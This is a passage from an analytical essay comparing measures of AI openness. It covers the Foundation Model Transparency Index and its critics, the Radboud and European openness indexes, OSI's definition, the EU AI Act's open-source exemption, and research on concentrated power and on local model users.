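| Computing power | One heading under documentation | Nine points, including energy, carbon and water |
| Evaluation | Test data, prompts, code and results | Points for results, and for the code and prompts needed to repeat them |
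| Rules for users | A heading under safeguards | Points for the rules and for how the developer enforces them |
| Use and effects after release | Headings for usage logs and impact assessments | Twelve points, including amount of use, countries, largest customers and benefits |

The difference between scoring disclosure and scoring access is clearest for training data. Developers earn most of the Index's training-data points by describing the data. They can earn one point for giving outsiders access to it, but naming a single independent organisation that has access is enough. Ai2's public datasets would earn no more on that indicator than a private arrangement with one university.

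If a company describes its training data without releasing it, readers have to trust the description. None of the 13 companies earned the point for measuring how much their training data overlaps with the tests they report. Outsiders can measure this overlap for Olmo because its training data is public.

Licences barely affect the score. All 13 companies earned the point for publishing their terms of use, although some of those terms would disqualify a model from every class of the Model Openness Framework. The index has no separate indicator for intermediate checkpoints.

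The Index covers what happens once people start using a model in much more detail. Its indicators include the largest business customers, government contracts, and any assessment of the model's benefits. Companies earned only 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, and none gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model. This information would help anyone studying AI's effect on the economy, and releasing more components would not supply it. Developers of open-weight models have particular difficulty collecting it because they cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

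### Does the score become the goal?

EleutherAI, the non-profit behind Pythia, published a long objection to the Index in October 2023, the month the first edition came out. In the Columbia paper, Basdevant and colleagues cite its central point, that transparency is useful because it helps people achieve other things, such as holding a company to account. If companies compete for a transparency score, EleutherAI argues, they may pursue the score and lose sight of its purpose. It quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

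According to the critique, a large company could hire people to write a document for every indicator without changing how it works or revealing much of use. Small developers and researchers could not afford to, so established firms would gain an advantage. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), the version of the critique posted on a co-author's site, defines transparency as "openness in good faith", which seems hard to score from a form.

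EleutherAI also objected to the weighting. By its count, releasing the weights and the training data earned only three points out of 100 in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 that year, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. BLOOM-Z, a research model related to BLOOM, lost points for not reporting which industries used it. Hugging Face, which the Index listed as the developer, could have found that out only by monitoring people who downloaded the model. EleutherAI rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%. The critics had a stake in the result because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, but their point about research models doesn't depend on the exact score.

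Because "transparency" is a vague term, Wan and colleagues argue for measuring it with specific questions, which show where companies stand and give them something to improve. They also have evidence that companies respond. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies had disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, some of them because of the Index. An earlier study had found no public information on this from 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House.

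Both sides therefore expect companies to write to score well, but they disagree about whether the resulting documents are useful. IBM's report is a good test because almost every answer follows the format of the sample answers. That could be a sign of coaching, but the contents are useful. IBM divided the $10 million cost of a Granite model into data processing, experiments, the final training run and later refinement, a breakdown that outsiders could hardly have estimated.

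Other points seem closer to what EleutherAI predicted. The company Writer earned the point for data acquisition methods with a short statement that it used public, licensed and computer-generated data but no customer data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. DeepSeek wrote more about its web pages, e-books and licensed data, but did not earn the point because it did not make clear whether it had collected the public material itself or used existing datasets, and did not fully explain the data for R1's later training.

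The 2025 edition addresses some of the criticism. Its indicators are stricter about vague answers and more lenient towards developers who cannot know their energy use. Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of these indicators. Every indicator still counts equally, so a company scores as much for publishing its organisation chart as for releasing its model's weights.

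## Two critiques of open-washing: false labels and concentrated power

DeepSeek and Meta publish their models' weights and call the models open source, yet both disclose less than some companies that release no weights. Two groups of researchers have objected to "open" AI for different reasons. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argue that most developers who use the label have not earned it. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that, contrary to many people's hopes, even a fully open model won't spread power over AI more widely.

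### Rating 46 systems part by part

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, surveyed 40 text generators and six image generators that their developers described as open. They rated the text generators on 14 dimensions:

- **Availability (5):** the source code, plus the data and weights for both the base model and the fine-tuned version that people use.
- **Documentation (6):** the code's documentation, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet on the training data.
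- **Access (3):** a packaged software release, an interface for programmers and the licence.

A system gets one point for each open dimension, half a point for each partly open one and nothing for each closed one. Every rating links to public evidence, so a developer who disagrees can check it.

The label covers models as different as BloomZ and Llama 2. The BigScience research project released BloomZ with its training code, a detailed account of its data and several peer-reviewed papers, including one on its carbon footprint. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the only code it released was scripts for running the model, and it asked people to request access to the weights. It described the training data as a new mix from publicly available sources, and did not release the more than one million human comparisons it used for fine-tuning.

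BloomZ, Ai2's OLMo and LLM360's AmberChat ranked near the top of the survey. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little beyond weights, and the systems from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral were all in the lower ranks. Many developers announced their models in blog posts with tables of test results, which look scientific but leave out details a reviewer would ask for. Stable Diffusion was by far the most open image generator, so outsiders could audit its training data. They found legal problems and disturbing material, which may help explain why other developers keep their training data private.

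Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think many developers describe their data vaguely to avoid legal scrutiny. That is plausible, but the documents alone cannot establish a motive. Blankvoort and Dingemanse suggest that DeepSeek's motive is commercial, because its carefully selected data may be its main advantage over competitors.

The ratings are also rougher for training data than for most other dimensions. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that even the most open developers in their survey often described their data without sharing it. Because every dimension counts equally, a convenient software package adds as much to a rating as a public dataset does.

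### DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo in the European index

The survey extended a public table that the Radboud researchers had started in July 2023. In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) relaunched it as the European Open Source AI Index, which now covers 15 features. The listing of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries, apparently ordered from most to least open. OLMo is fourth and DeepSeek-R1 is 66th.

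| Entry in the index | Place out of 123 | Result in the Open Source Initiative's trial |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 3 | BLOOM, the base model, would probably pass with different legal terms |
| OLMo | 4 | Passed (early version) |
| Pythia | 8 | Passed |
| T5 | 21 | Passed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | Not in the trial; fails by the Definition's rules |
| Llama 2 | 103 | Failed |
| Crystal | 111 | Passed, as CrystalCoder |

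The index and the trial mostly agree, except on Crystal. It met OSI's requirements for code and data information but is near the bottom of this list, so its entry may be incomplete. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index, but its Granite model is only 71st here. However, the two projects assessed different versions of Granite.

R1's exact place means little because the listing gives no scores, and long runs of names in reverse alphabetical order suggest many ties. R1 was also in the middle in January 2025, when Blankvoort and Dingemanse judged it slightly more open than Llama, mainly because people could get its weights and use its programming interface more easily. Neither advantage shows how DeepSeek trained the model.

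Keeping so many entries up to date is hard. In December 2025, R1's entry in the European Open Source AI Index still listed no peer-reviewed paper, although *Nature* had published one that September. OLMo's ranking is better supported, because it also came first, with a score of 89, in a separate openness index from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models.

### A line or a scale

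Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that people should rate how open each part of an AI system is, because any single test will attract lobbying. If the licence alone decides whether a model counts as open, a developer can put an approved licence on the weights, the part that outsiders find hardest to interpret, and claim the benefits of open source. They compare this with fair-trade coffee, which began by getting small farmers better terms. Large companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé later adopted the label, and its standards weakened.

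The choice of test also changes how open the field looks. Almost half of the text generators in the survey appear open when judged by weights alone, but only a handful do when judged by fine-tuning data.

OSI's case for a clear line starts from its four freedoms. A small company cannot tell from a score of nine out of 14 whether it may use a model for any purpose without asking permission. BLOOMZ comes third in the European index even though its licence restricts what people may do with it, so a business that relied on the ranking could break the licence. A clear line can still allow for differences among the licences that meet it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that OSI's definition of open-source software is binary, but some open-source licences require people to pass on the same rights with any modified version and others do not.

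The argument about lobbying is weaker against OSI's final Definition than against a pure licence test, because version 1.0, which came out after the survey, also requires training code and data information. A scale doesn't end the lobbying either, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse themselves expect companies to argue that the easiest dimensions should count most.

They also judge which systems qualify as open. They write that, of the two systems they compare, only BloomZ can substantially claim to be open source, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld make the same kind of judgement about OLMo and Llama. In their survey they accept that a regulator may need a cut-off, and want it to be based on detailed public ratings. That seems compatible with OSI's aim, although the two sides would put the cut-off in different places. A buyer could use the cut-off to check permissions and the ratings to see what is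 missing.

### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

The label has legal consequences in the European Union. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote about a February 2024 draft of the AI Act, and the final law kept the kind of exemption that worried them. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the first two duties.

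To qualify for the exemption, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and share the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a licence does not count as open if the developer limits people to research or non-commercial use, sets extra terms for companies with many users, or charges for access to the model. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, so they appear not to qualify.

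The Commission requires much less of what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse care about most. A developer can qualify for the exemption without releasing any training data or training code. R1 appears to meet the conditions, with its MIT licence, public weights and technical report. It also seems to fall below the systemic-risk threshold. Its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by a common estimate that multiplies six operations by the 37 billion parameters active at any one time and the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B should qualify too, although the European index ranks the two models' families more than 60 places apart.

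The training summary could narrow that gap, because open-source developers have to publish it too. In the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the largest sources of text collected from the web. But for models already on the market in August 2025, such as R1, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The label could become even more valuable. *The EU Open Source Policy* (Muto, 2026) reports that the Commission published an Open Source Strategy on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty.

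### What a true label leaves out

In *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 working paper that *Nature* published in revised form in 2024, Widder, West and Whittaker accept that releasing every part of an AI system under open licences brings real benefits. Outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on the system, and some can audit it. They then ask what else a person needs to build a large model and get it to users.

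Training a large model most obviously requires computing power, in the form of thousands of specialised chips. Most of them come from Nvidia, which also controls the software programmers use to run them. Training also requires people to label data, rank answers and filter out disturbing material. A developer can publish the dataset those workers produced, but a newcomer still has to pay workers to produce the next one.

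Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the two best-known development frameworks (software toolkits for building models). Anyone can use them for free, but the companies gain influence over how everyone else builds AI, and outside programmers improve the tools without pay. A finished model also has to reach customers, often through the cloud services of the same large companies.

Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not ensure democratic access to AI or meaningful competition. They add that some companies use the language of openness to strengthen their market position and resist regulation.

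Olmo is a useful test of the claim that only giant firms can build models from scratch, because its developer, Ai2, has released so much. Training the original 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took nearly 1.4 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $2.75 million, excluding experiments and salaries. Few university departments could afford to repeat it, but many medium-sized companies could. The claim is therefore too strong for models of this size, though it is more convincing for the largest ones. Ai2 still depended on Nvidia's chips.

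R1 complicates the point about competition. Any cloud company with enough hardware can host the model's weights, so DeepSeek cannot charge whatever it likes for access. The open weights create real competition in running the model, but they do much less to help a newcomer train a rival.

The two critiques therefore call for different remedies. If DeepSeek called R1 "open-weight" instead of "open source", that would answer Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's complaint about the label but not Widder and colleagues' complaint about concentrated power. Olmo already does well by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's standard, but the complaint about power still applies to it.

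Paris and colleagues analysed 98 uses of "open" across academic fields, from open surgery to open education. They found that writers define openness by a thing's properties, by the actions it allows or by the effects people want from it. These categories help separate the disputes over open AI: Liesenfeld and Dingemanse rate properties, OSI starts from actions, and Widder and colleagues are mainly concerned with effects.

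### From released parts to real use

In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) examine how a release can have the right properties and still fail to have its intended effects. They borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in interactions among people, machines and institutions as well as in broken parts.

Their example is an imaginary language model for a minority dialect. An organisation releases the weights, code, data and documentation under open licences, hoping that speakers of the dialect will adapt the model themselves. But the community may lack computing power or money for maintenance, or may not know that "open source" means they can change the model. Somebody else may own the training data. They draw five lessons from the case, including that an assessment should consider the intended users and continue after release.

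This is a good account of what a checklist misses, but the case is invented, and Paris and Rismani do not test whether their method predicts failures better than a list of components would. The method would also be difficult to turn into a label, because the same model could be open in practice to a company with engineers and closed to a village school, and its developer does not control the price of chips. The lessons seem more useful to an organisation planning a release for a particular group.

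In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied people who already use released models. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own computer. They then closely analysed a sample of 134 posts (the paper gives the number as 124 elsewhere).

Some members were purists about the term "open source", though they disagreed about what it requires. One group wanted the data and code needed to rebuild a model. Another thought the code for running the model was enough, and compared weights to the icons in a computer program, which users can replace with their own. Pragmatists cared more about what they could do with a release. One valued the weights far more than the source of a language model, which he or she called "economically useless" because hardly anyone can afford to retrain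 the model.

Members liked being able to keep private data on their own machines and avoid unannounced changes to online services. One used a local model in therapy work to protect patients' privacy. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. But the savings depend on the work. Another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices.

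Lee and colleagues use these findings to answer both critiques. Forum members knew what developers had withheld and often decided the weights were worth having anyway. They also gained some control over their tools, even without the means to train a large model. When the creator of one fine-tuned model could not afford to make larger versions, other members donated computing power and trained them.

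The reply to Widder and colleagues is the better one, because it identifies control over one's own copy of a model as a benefit that their focus on market power can obscure. But that control doesn't give users influence over what the next model will be like, and forum members themselves worried that only large companies could afford to train good models. The reply about open-washing is more limited, because people who join a forum about running models at home are unusually well informed. Their experience shows little about whether the label misleads journalists, officials or ordinary customers.

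### Testing the Columbia framework

Basdevant and colleagues titled the literature survey in their Columbia paper "Beyond 'Open Bashing' and 'Open Washing'", but the survey does not mention either term again. They include the Radboud project's original table in the survey and classify it as a score. The Columbia framework covers most of the same parts as the table, often in more detail, but it has no levels for rating them and no rule about evidence.

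The framework's distinction between models and systems can still help expose a misleading claim. Proton, a European company known for private email, advertised its Lumo assistant as fully open source. Dingemanse found public code only for the mobile and web apps and put Lumo last in the European index. Proton replied that Lumo was not a model and used open models, including OLMo 2. Both positions fit the Columbia stack, because Lumo contained some open models but Proton had not published the system prompt or the method for choosing which model answers a question. The case fit the European index less well, and Dingemanse conceded that Lumo might not belong in it.

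A framework that sets no threshold for openness can also make open-washing easier. A developer that releases only weights can describe them as one of several legitimate forms of openness, and nobody can say it has failed. If the developer fills in the table itself, it can give most of the space to what it has released, whereas an independent reviewer would make the gaps just as visible. Dingemanse credits the index's team with getting developers such as Mistral to replace "open source" with the more accurate "open weights". The team had no formal pass mark, but it published its evidence and was willing to say that a label was wrong.

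The framework addresses the critique about power less well. Basdevant and colleagues include chips and other infrastructure, and they acknowledge that expensive hardware can concentrate access and influence in well-resourced laboratories. They mention labour problems under data documentation, and they list the question of when "open source capture" is harmful as unresolved. But they also list competition among the benefits of openness, including a better position for new entrants and smaller companies, without separating competition to run models from competition to train them. Their survey of 13 earlier projects and publications omits Widder and colleagues' paper.

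Because of these omissions, a completed table shows whether a developer has released its training code and documented its chips, but not who owns the cloud service on which most customers will run the model. Examining the second critique would require the framework to record who controls each layer as well as what outsiders can obtain from it.
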